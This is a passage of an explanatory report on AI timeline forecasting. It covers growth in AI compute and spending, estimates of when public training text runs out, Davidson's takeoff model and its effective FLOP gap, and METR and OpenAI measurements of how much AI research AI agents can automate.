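Growth in chip production has since been near the top of the projected range. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2024 projection counted chips, but because each chip was becoming about 1.4 times as fast every year, it implied that computing power would grow 1.8- to 2.8-fold a year.

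Total installed capacity had been growing faster than this, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, because the 2023 surge was large compared with the few chips that existed before it. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth was slowing further, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

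Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If annual sales grew 2.5-fold each year, the total would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that the world would need about 100 million by 2030 for a developer with a fifth of them to carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Power has also kept up with the growth implied by the 2024 study, in which AI data centres in North America would go from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW two years later. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of computing power since 2022 at 72%, or about 7 GW. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count in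 June 2026. An Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has already reached 1.1 GW, above the 1 GW low end of the 2024 study's range for a single campus in 2030.

The weaker part of the 2024 study is its assumption about how much power a single training run would get. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally among training, experiments and running finished models. Applying those shares to the 30 GW leaves 1 to 1.5 GW for a single run instead of 8 GW, well short of the 6 GW required. The comparison is rough because a company can concentrate its chips on one run for a few months, and the leading developers' share is rising.

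### Who will pay

The leading developers' rising share of the world's computing power obscures how much growth in training compute depends on investment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. Developers can grow faster than the total only until they hold most of it. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years.

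After that, their compute could grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's compute grew nearly as fast, and since chips improve by only about 30% a year, spending would have to more than double annually. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five largest cloud companies are on course to spend more on investment than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks spending could keep more than doubling each year only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. This makes the forecast partly circular, because the growth of compute then depends on how capable AI becomes, which the timeline model is supposed to predict.

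The scenarios below start from the largest known training run, that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In each scenario, the largest run grows in proportion to the quantity in the first column.

| Scenario from 2025 | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier trend continues | 5× | 0.70 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Trend assumed in the 2024 study | 4× | 0.60 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
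| Growth falls to that of chip sales | 2.5× | 0.40 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Spending stops growing | 1.3× | 0.11 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The scenarios span three orders of magnitude by 2030. The first and third extrapolate well-measured trends, and choosing between them requires a judgment about investors and customers that compute data can't provide. Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year in late 2026, which favours the faster scenarios for now. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concludes that exponential growth will probably continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation, bottlenecks in chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most likely causes of a departure from that trend. Uncertainty about compute growth has therefore narrowed for past years and for the next one or two, for which companies have already ordered chips and started buildings. It has hardly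 narrowed for the 2030s, where compute-based models place much of their probability.

### What counts as training compute

The historical series is also becoming harder to extend. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had limited data on the training runs of closed frontier models since early 2025, and that the "largest known" run may no longer be the largest. Its researchers increasingly rely on indirect evidence such as chip sales, company accounts, building permits and satellite images of data centres. This evidence shows how much compute a company has, but not how much it used to train a particular model.

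Reinforcement learning makes training compute even harder to count. Developers of reasoning models have the model attempt many problems and then reinforce the successful attempts, so much of the compute goes into running the model to generate training material. Epoch AI faced this problem on a small scale in 2024, when it excluded the two Go programs partly because most of their compute had gone into simulated games. Excluding them changed the measured growth rate by almost a quarter. That choice was defensible when Go programs were unusual, but the leading language models now use compute in a similar way.

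A forecaster could avoid the boundary problem by counting all the compute that a developer uses for research, but the share of total compute that goes to research is not constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If the research share had been two-thirds in 2024, for example, OpenAI's research compute would have grown only threefold while its total compute grew fourfold.

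The FLOP is a less reliable unit than it was. A chip running an AI agent spends much of its time moving data to and from memory, so its arithmetic speed is a weaker guide to how much work it can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

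## The stock of training data

None of the four components of Cotra's model covers training data. Cotra acknowledged the gap in the 2020 report and advised readers to lower its probabilities, without saying by how much, in case datasets and training environments were not ready when the compute was. Cotra told Filan she thought errors from outside the model were considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside it.

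The model did not include the stock of training data, so no sensitivity analysis could have shown that it mattered. The warning about data came from research on how to train language models efficiently.

### How text became a possible limit

Before 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models on about the same amount of text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Because this approach required little additional text, developers were unlikely to run out.

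For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and two other larger models on a wide range of tasks.

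The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Setting N to D/20 in the earlier formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, gives the compute C that suits a dataset of D tokens:

**C ≈ 0.3 × D²**

Ten times as much compute therefore calls for about three times as much text. If the compute used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, their datasets also have to grow 2.0- to 2.2-fold each year. Epoch estimated that the world's stock of text was growing by about 7% a year, so demand would eventually catch up with supply if nothing else changed.

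The blogger nostalgebraist, who had earlier criticised Cotra's report, drew this conclusion in a 2022 post called *chinchilla's wild implications*. The post estimated that there was too little high-quality text to train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Epoch's study *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) followed in November and cites the post first as background. The study also drew on existing measurements, because Sevilla's group had planned since June 2021, before Chinchilla existed, to record dataset sizes.

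So the stated motivation was an argument about scaling laws. The technical paper cites no timeline model, and neither document mentions a sensitivity finding. Matthew Barnett, one of Cotra's critics, commented on a draft, but that shows only that the two groups were in touch.

### The first estimate

The technical paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compares the supply of training data with demand for every year to 2100. For supply, it starts with all text, whatever the quality. It gives five estimates of this stock, based on evidence such as the number of internet users, the size of the indexed web and the output of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The medians range from about 100 trillion words for Common Crawl to almost 150 quadrillion for all digitally recorded speech and writing.

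The combined estimate was 740 trillion words, with a 90% interval of about 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion. The researchers interpreted the range as reflecting different amounts of effort to collect data. A company like Google could very likely get 100 trillion words, while ten quadrillion would require a worldwide project to record people's phone calls and private messages.

Developers prefer text that is better than the average web page, so the researchers separately estimated the stock of high-quality data from books, scientific papers and computer code. For papers, they took the 114 million English articles online in 2014, added 50% for later articles, and multiplied by an average length of 6,000 words, which gives about a trillion words. Books and code brought the total to several trillion. In three datasets that developers had used for large language models, these sources made up 30%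 to 50% of the text, and filtered web pages and other online writing made up most of the rest. Scaling up the total to include the other text in the same proportion gave about 9 trillion words.

The researchers made two projections of demand, both starting from the largest dataset as of October 2022, about 2 trillion words. One continued the historical trend, in which datasets doubled about every 16 months. The other used Epoch's projections of training compute to calculate how much text would suit each year's largest run. The table gives the median year in which each projection reaches the stock, with 90% intervals.

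| Stock in 2022 | Size (words) | Datasets follow past growth | Datasets follow compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 9 trillion (4.6–17 trillion) | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| All text | 740 trillion (70 trillion–70 quadrillion) | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |

The intervals for high-quality text are only about two years wide, mostly because demand grows so fast that the size of the stock has little effect on when it runs out. At 1.7-fold growth a year, a stock four times as large lasts less than three years longer. The intervals also left out uncertainty about what counts as high-quality text, and the estimate later proved wrong on that point.

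Villalobos and colleagues did not expect AI progress to stop in 2024. They listed ways around the limit, including synthetic data (text that AI systems generate), better filters for low-quality text, and algorithms that learn more from each word. They also polled members of their own team, who on average gave a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This forecast is much milder than the exhaustion dates suggest, and it is based more on opinion than on the model.

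The estimate did not enter the next major timeline model. Seven months later, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, listed as a limitation that the framework covered software and compute "but not data/environments". Davidson almost certainly knew about the data study, since Sevilla had helped program the model, and Besiroglu and Hobbhahn, two more of the study's co-authors, had commented on the report. Leaving data out was defensible if a serious slowdown had only a one-in-five chance by 2040, but it meant that nobody could use the model to see how much a data limit would change the forecast.

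### The 2024 revision

In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is about 0.8 English words.) "Effective" means that they removed text too poor to train on and allowed for training on the same text more than once. They gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers would be using the whole stock.

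The 2022 estimate for high-quality text was equivalent to about 10 trillion tokens. Two findings by other researchers account for most of the thirtyfold increase. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers. Web pages are far more plentiful, so this raised the estimate fivefold. In the same year, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss in performance, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

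This thirtyfold increase moved the expected date by only four years, from 2024 to 2028. Because demand slightly more than doubles each year, an increase of that size should add four to five years. The revised date was still well outside the 2022 interval.

The 2024 forecast also depends on how much developers overtrain their models, which means training them on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often go far beyond that ratio because a small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a large one trained on less text. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tenfold. If the number of tokens per parameter rises by a factor of k while compute stays the same, the dataset grows by a factor of √k. Fivefold overtraining therefore needs 2.2 times as much text, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that it would use up the stock in 2027, a year earlier than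 otherwise. Hundredfold overtraining, which they thought could be the most profitable choice under some assumptions about demand, needs ten times as much text and would have used up the stock by 2025.

Developers could also keep enlarging their models while the dataset stays fixed. Using DeepMind's scaling law, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before the gains level off.

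The missing parameter's effect on a timeline model depends on the compute requirement. By the formula above, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, would use about 180 trillion tokens, which the 2024 stock would cover. A run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the median of Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, would use about 300 quadrillion, a thousand times the stock. Better algorithms would lower the compute requirement and so the amount of text needed, but anyone who accepts the higher anchors has to assume that most of the training data will be something other than public human text.

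Epoch AI used the new stock estimate in its study of whether scaling could continue through 2030. Including images, audio and video, it projected a stock equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by that year. Because training compute scales with the square of the amount of data, this fiftyfold range made data the most uncertain of the study's four constraints, as The Decoder reported.

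### Licences, images and video

The leading developers do not publish what they train on, so neither exhaustion forecast can be checked directly. Two rough calculations suggest that the 2024 forecast is still on track. If the largest dataset had 2 trillion words in 2022 and grew 2.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI later estimated, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. The largest known training run in 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the level that exhausts the stock, in 2028. Both calculations assume that developers keep using their compute mainly to train on human text.

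Some developers responded by buying access to data. PBS's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data* reported in June 2024 that companies such as OpenAI and Google were signing deals for Reddit posts and news articles. Most of that writing is already public, so the deals mainly determine who may use the existing stock and add little to it. Private messages would add much more, but Villalobos and colleagues excluded them because using them raises legal problems and rival companies hold them on separate platforms.

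Images and video could add to the stock, but nobody knows how much text they are equivalent to. The 2024 studies counted an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, and Epoch AI thought that such data would plausibly triple the stock. A year later, in its report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI said that these data might increase the stock tenfold or more. The new figure also depends on how current systems split images into tokens, and does not measure how much a model learns from them. Epoch AI noted that performance on images still lagged behind performance on text.

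### Generated data as a substitute

The larger change was in synthetic data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues said that it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields, such as mathematics and coding. By September 2025, Epoch AI reported that the latest frontier models were widely believed to rely on it heavily. Synthetic text is easy to produce in quantity. OpenAI's systems were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, and a year at that rate would produce about an eighth as much text as the stock of human text.

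Reasoning models learn from another kind of generated data, their own successful attempts at problems. A problem and the program that checks its answers form a reinforcement-learning environment. In software engineering, for example, the environment can be a piece of code with tests that a correct repair must pass. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 started its reasoning training with tens of millions of human-written tokens and generated trillions more, or roughly 100,000 for each human-written token.

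With ratios like that, training compute can grow without a matching increase in human text, and the formula behind the exhaustion dates no longer matches what developers do. This approach also turns part of the data problem into a compute problem, because the developer needs compute to generate the attempts, simulate the environment, and sometimes run a second model that judges the result.

Generated data may not be able to replace human text in general. A model can only write what it has already learned to write, and Epoch AI mentions early evidence that reasoning training may not reach abilities missing from the underlying model. A checker does add outside information, though. If one attempt in a thousand passes the tests, the developer can use the results to pick it out, and the model alone could not have done so. The first reasoning models used far less compute for reinforcement learning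 than for pretraining, so their success shows that a small amount of checked practice is very useful to a model already trained on much of the internet, but not that generated data could replace human text in pretraining.

Demand for human-made training data has meanwhile shifted from ordinary text to problems for models to solve. Epoch AI expects prices to rise for difficult tasks with checkable answers and for data that fills particular gaps, such as programming languages with little public code. Besiroglu, a co-author of both data studies, left Epoch AI to help lead Mechanize, a startup that builds virtual work environments and training data for AI developers.

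The projected exhaustion date has hardly changed since. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*, the *Index* still cites projections of 2026 to 2032. The research did let forecasters estimate the stock of usable public text to within about a factor of three either way. But the date when developers use up that text has become less informative about AI progress. Training compute kept growing through 2024, when high-quality text was first projected to run out, and Epoch AI expects enough data for scaling to continue to 2030 if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful.

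A timeline model would now need an estimate of how useful generated data is compared with human text, which varies by task. Where a program can check an answer in seconds, developers can use compute to generate more data, and a compute-based model already roughly accounts for that compute. Where the result of an action takes months to appear, as in running a company or choosing a research direction, each checked example is slow and expensive to obtain. Cotra had called this difficulty effective horizon length.

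## The 2023 takeoff model and the search for a measure of research automation

Cotra's model left out training data and the help that AI systems can give to AI research. Davidson built that help into the 2023 takeoff model, which Epoch AI programmed. Its main purpose was to estimate takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from having a large economic effect to being able to do all mental work. The model measures this as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by the money people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they made this a priority, and that there is enough compute to run the copies needed to replace the people doing the task.

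### A model in which AI speeds up research

As in Cotra's model, full automation becomes possible when the largest training run reaches a compute requirement, which Davidson's central scenario puts at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's model adds a schedule of what AI can do before that point. In the central scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks once the largest run reaches 10³² effective FLOP. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between these two requirements, here four orders of magnitude. A fixed rule in the model's code sets the requirements for other shares of tasks.

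| Effective compute of the largest run (FLOP) | Share of cognitive tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| 10³⁰·⁶ | 5% |
| 10³¹·¹ | 10% |
| 10³² | 20% |
| 10³³·⁷ | 50% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% |

The simulation advances in short time steps. At each step it multiplies software quality, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then looks up the share of tasks that AI can do with that much. AI takes over those tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. All three speed up, so the next step starts with better algorithms, cheaper compute and more money. Davidson also assumed that investment would grow faster once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors "woke up" to its potential.

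Automation raises output in two ways. If AI does half the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles the output of each task. AI may also do far more of its half than people did, but the tasks left to people then limit total output. Under Davidson's guess about the strength of that bottleneck, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That is 1.25 to 2 times for a fifth of the tasks, 2 to 8 times for half of them, and 4 to 64 times for three-quarters. Davidson worked the example for the whole economy and applied the same reasoning to research, where most of the acceleration would therefore come late in the process of automation.

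Without help from AI, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years at the average speed Davidson expected, 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. In the full simulation, which includes more delays, the crossing takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it.

Davidson and Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the model's website, gives the resulting dates.

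| Percentile | AI could do 20% of AI research tasks | AI could do all AI research tasks | AI could do all cognitive tasks | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2026 | 2029 | 2029 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2036 | 2042 | 2043 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2055 | 2069 | 2070 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2082 | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

The "research" columns cover both software and chips, and the takeoff column counts only simulations that reached full automation before 2100. Davidson's median date of 2043 is ten years earlier than Cotra's 2053, although he used Cotra's distribution for the training-compute requirement. In the central scenario, AI's own contribution to progress accounts for about six years of the difference between the two models, and faster growth in spending for about two. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2033 and the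 median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

### Seven parameters

To find out which inputs mattered most, Davidson changed each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Aggressive values are those that make takeoff faster. The table lists the top seven inputs in Davidson's order, with the research relevant to each.

| Rank | Parameter | Later research |
|---|---|---|
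| 1 | Training-compute requirement | The Direct Approach, and forecasts that replace the requirement with task length |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | No direct measurement |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty: how much is lost when more people do research at the same time | Mostly joint estimates with software returns |
| 4 | Software returns: how much better software gets when research effort doubles | Several estimates from past research |
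| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy | Many measurements of AI research, without the comparison |
| 6 | How much the tasks AI cannot do hold back research | Work on a related limit, the compute needed for experiments |
| 7 | How far extra thinking time can replace training compute | Reasoning models, which developers built for their own purposes |

This ranking is for the length of takeoff, and a ranking for the arrival date could look different. For example, if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a narrower FLOP gap shortens takeoff but delays full automation, because AI starts helping with research later.

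The ranking was also rough. Epoch AI described the analysis as "superficial", and an outside reviewer had asked for a better one before the report came out. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer objected that changing one input while holding the rest at their defaults can mislead, because the effect may depend on those defaults. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and checking which inputs correlated with the results across the random simulations.

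The reviewer thought the seventh parameter deserved much more weight. Davidson cited an OpenAI experiment in which having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and pick the best one improved its performance as much as making it 30 times larger. Davidson thought such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude and bring the central date forward by about five years, but the published model left this option off by default. The reviewer also wrote that some new "chain of thought" trick, in which a model reasons step by step, might bring full automation within a few years. Reasoning models, which use this approach, arrived soon afterwards but have not yet brought full automation.

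The fifth parameter compares AI research with the whole economy, but most of the work below covers only the AI research side. The FLOP gap received the least attention, even though it ranked second.

### Nobody measured the effective FLOP gap

Davidson estimated the gap from several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the requirement | The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's systems to full automation | Below about 9 |
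| Progress of language models | GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size | People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, so a tenfold increase might cross the gap | About 2 |
| Horizon length | Easy tasks may need training with feedback after seconds, and hard ones feedback after a month | Above 5 |
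| Difficulty of automating part of a job | AI may have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before firms can use it for part of one | Smaller |
| Overall judgement | | About 4, with a range of 1 to 8 |

Later data showed effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude takes about one to eight years to cross without any speedup from AI, so the size of the gap alone can determine whether takeoff is sudden or gradual.

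The reviewer called the gap "probably the most important input" and thought some of the evidence was about the wrong question. Davidson's full report considers how much compute AI needs to go from weak to strong human performance in a single field, such as Go. That range includes many players who could never earn a living from the game. It also leaves out differences between fields, and AI had already passed the best people in some fields before it could do anything useful in others. The reviewer compared the problem to a landscape in which each point's height is the difficulty of a task for AI. The gap is the height of the tallest peak above the lowest valley, which can't be found by measuring the slope of one hill.

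A further criticism was that Davidson treated lower bounds as estimates. If the gap is at least two orders of magnitude by one argument and at least five by another, then it is at least five, and blending the two gives an answer that is too low. Some bounds might also need to be added together. If the hardest language tasks need four orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest, and learning by trial and error needs another four, the total is eight. On this reasoning, the true gap is probably wider than Davidson's central value. Scott Alexander's criticism on Astral Codex Ten was milder, but he described the estimate as the product of "hand-wavy considerations".

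The reviewer also questioned effective compute as a unit of measurement, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, an effect that Gundlach and colleagues later measured. The reviewer calculated that going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would increase this advantage about 150-fold. If such effects are common, effective compute is not a single quantity, and the size of the gap depends on which algorithms a forecaster uses to measure it.

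None of these problems led to a study that measured the gap, partly because of how the gap is defined. To find the lower end, researchers would need to know when AI could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, and nobody keeps a list of those tasks. The upper end is again the training compute required for a system that does not exist. In the full text of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson conceded that such quantities are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today".

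Researchers turned instead to the narrower question of how much of AI research AI systems can already do. This bears on the gap because the model requires an estimate of when AI starts to speed up its own development.

### Asking researchers

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Epoch AI's Owen (2024) reported open-ended interviews with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Owen's stated reason was that the automation of AI research is crucial for forecasting and that researchers disagree enormously about it. In an earlier survey, researchers' predictions for when all of an AI researcher's tasks would be automated had ranged from years to centuries away. Owen wanted to describe the work in detail, find out why predictions differ, and collect opinions on how to test AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) paid for the study and published a short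 notice with the same title, which likewise named differing predictions and better tests as AISI's interests. Neither the report nor the notice mentioned the FLOP gap or Davidson's ranking, although Epoch AI had programmed Davidson's model only a year earlier.

The researchers agreed that engineering work, such as writing and debugging code, would drive automation over the following five years, but they disagreed about the pace. Two expected AI agents to turn plain-language instructions into finished experiments, which could automate at least half of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one described a 20–50% gain in productivity as an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between.

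Owen also showed them sample test problems and asked what it would mean if AI could solve them. One was to replace a component of a language model with a version that needs less computation, retrain the model and measure the result. Another was to find an error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight thought that AI able to solve such problems would automate a substantial share of their hours, and one put the share at 60%. Another expected to save only hours or days in a project of several months. Six of the eight doubted that AI would reach this level soon.

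Interviews with eight people are too few for precise estimates, but they revealed a problem with measuring automation as a share of tasks. Choosing what to study was vital to the result but took little time, while engineering took most of the time. AI could therefore automate most of the hours worked while people still made the most important decisions.

### Timing people at work

METR has studied the question with tests and experiments. Its research-engineering benchmark gives AI agents open-ended machine-learning problems and compares their results with those of human experts. Of all the groups' motives, the one in METR (2025) is closest to the takeoff models. METR noted that some economic models predict a dramatic acceleration if AI automates AI research, with many years of progress compressed into months, and that developers consider the ability to automate this research one to watch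 for. It added that people still disagree a great deal about what the measurements imply.

Benchmarks measure what AI can do in a test, which may differ from how much it helps people at work. To measure that help, METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

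METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect was changing. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) warned that the results were an unreliable signal and probably understated the benefit.

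The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One said they avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on other things in the meantime. The design therefore failed for the people whose work AI had changed the most, and METR expects this problem to get worse as AI improves.

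METR called AI's effect on developers' productivity "an important input to AI R&D acceleration". It plans to try shorter and more intensive trials, trials with fixed tasks, and records of how developers use AI.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's own impressions. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, and that they worked three times as fast. Answering the same question for different dates, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Yet the trial that began in February 2025 had found that AI slowed people down. That trial studied a different group and measured speed rather than value, but its developers had also misjudged how much AI helped them. METR's own staff gave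 lower answers in the survey than any other group, perhaps because they remembered that finding.

Epoch AI tried a method that needs no volunteers. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change that engineers had made to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. By their estimates, on a small but growing fraction of working days, a single contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates depend on the judgement of AI models, and much of what researchers do never appears in a code repository.

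### Task lists and success rates

By 2026 forecasters were criticizing their own evidence. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, argues that forecasts of research automation extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as compute or the length of tasks that AI can complete, when the question is how close AI is to doing AI research. They called this "streetlighting", after the habit of searching where the light is best, and proposed listing everything that AI researchers do instead.

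O\*NET is an American database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks, which economists use to estimate the effects of AI on jobs. Its tasks for computer researchers, such as analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, are too vague for tracking automation. The Epoch AI list has more than sixty specific tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The researchers divided a task further if AI might automate its parts at very different times. They then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task while a person supervises and approves. The researchers described the ratings as quite subjective and hoped a better version would produce a trend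 that forecasters could extrapolate.

Within three months, OpenAI had used Epoch AI's list of six groups to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that output in all six groups had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. By mid-August the research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The agents' success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, had generally risen. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

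The company said it published the data to inform public debate by helping outsiders understand how AI systems were contributing to progress inside leading laboratories. It also hoped to encourage other companies to publish similar data. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers, because the hardest tasks to automate become the new bottlenecks.

A sequel in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), aimed more specifically to show what agents' uneven performance indicates about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

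| Tasks, by the time a person would need | Success without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

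### From a share of tasks to the FLOP gap

These figures look like the share of tasks that Davidson's model needs, and can be converted into an estimate of its gap. If the success rate on two- to four-hour tasks were the share of research that AI can automate, going from 23% to 46% would cover about a third of the gap under the model's rule. Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year rises by about 0.6 orders of magnitude in the seven months from March to October, so the whole gap would be a little under two orders of magnitude, near the bottom of Davidson's range.

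That answer is not very reliable, because the success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. METR's trial showed how strongly people select tasks according to what they expect from AI. The rate understates agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstates it if researchers learn which jobs agents do well. The mix of tasks matters as much. At the November figures, a company whose agents spend half their tasks on monitoring and half on serving code would have a success rate of 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would reach about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

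The conversion also assumes that AI will automate the hard tasks on the schedule in the model's code. Denain, Kwon and Ho pointed out that forecasters don't know which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates sharply. Some tasks, such as writing memos to human colleagues, may be unnecessary, new ones may appear, and AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. An increase in the share of easy tasks AI can do is little evidence of when it will manage the last few hard ones, and the difficulty of the hardest task determines the size of the gap. Outsiders also can't match success rates to effective compute, because developers don't publish the training compute of their best models.

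A good list of tasks could still locate the lower end of the gap. In Davidson's simulations, AI had a 10% chance of being able to readily automate 20% of AI research tasks by about October 2026, the same month as OpenAI's latest figures. If a careful count showed that AI had passed 20%, forecasters would know roughly how much effective compute it took. By the growth rates above, effective compute is now about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10³² FLOP at which the central scenario puts the automation of 20% of tasks in the wider economy. Davidson assumed that research would be only slightly easier to automate than the wider economy.

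Such a finding would require a change to the model but would not show which change is right. If the gap is still four orders of magnitude, full automation needs about 10³³ FLOP and is roughly four years away at the current growth rate, before counting any acceleration from AI. If full automation still needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is about seven orders of magnitude and the wait is roughly seven years. Measuring the share of research that AI can do today cannot distinguish between these cases, because they differ only in how hard the remaining tasks are.

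## Returns to research effort and the limits set by compute

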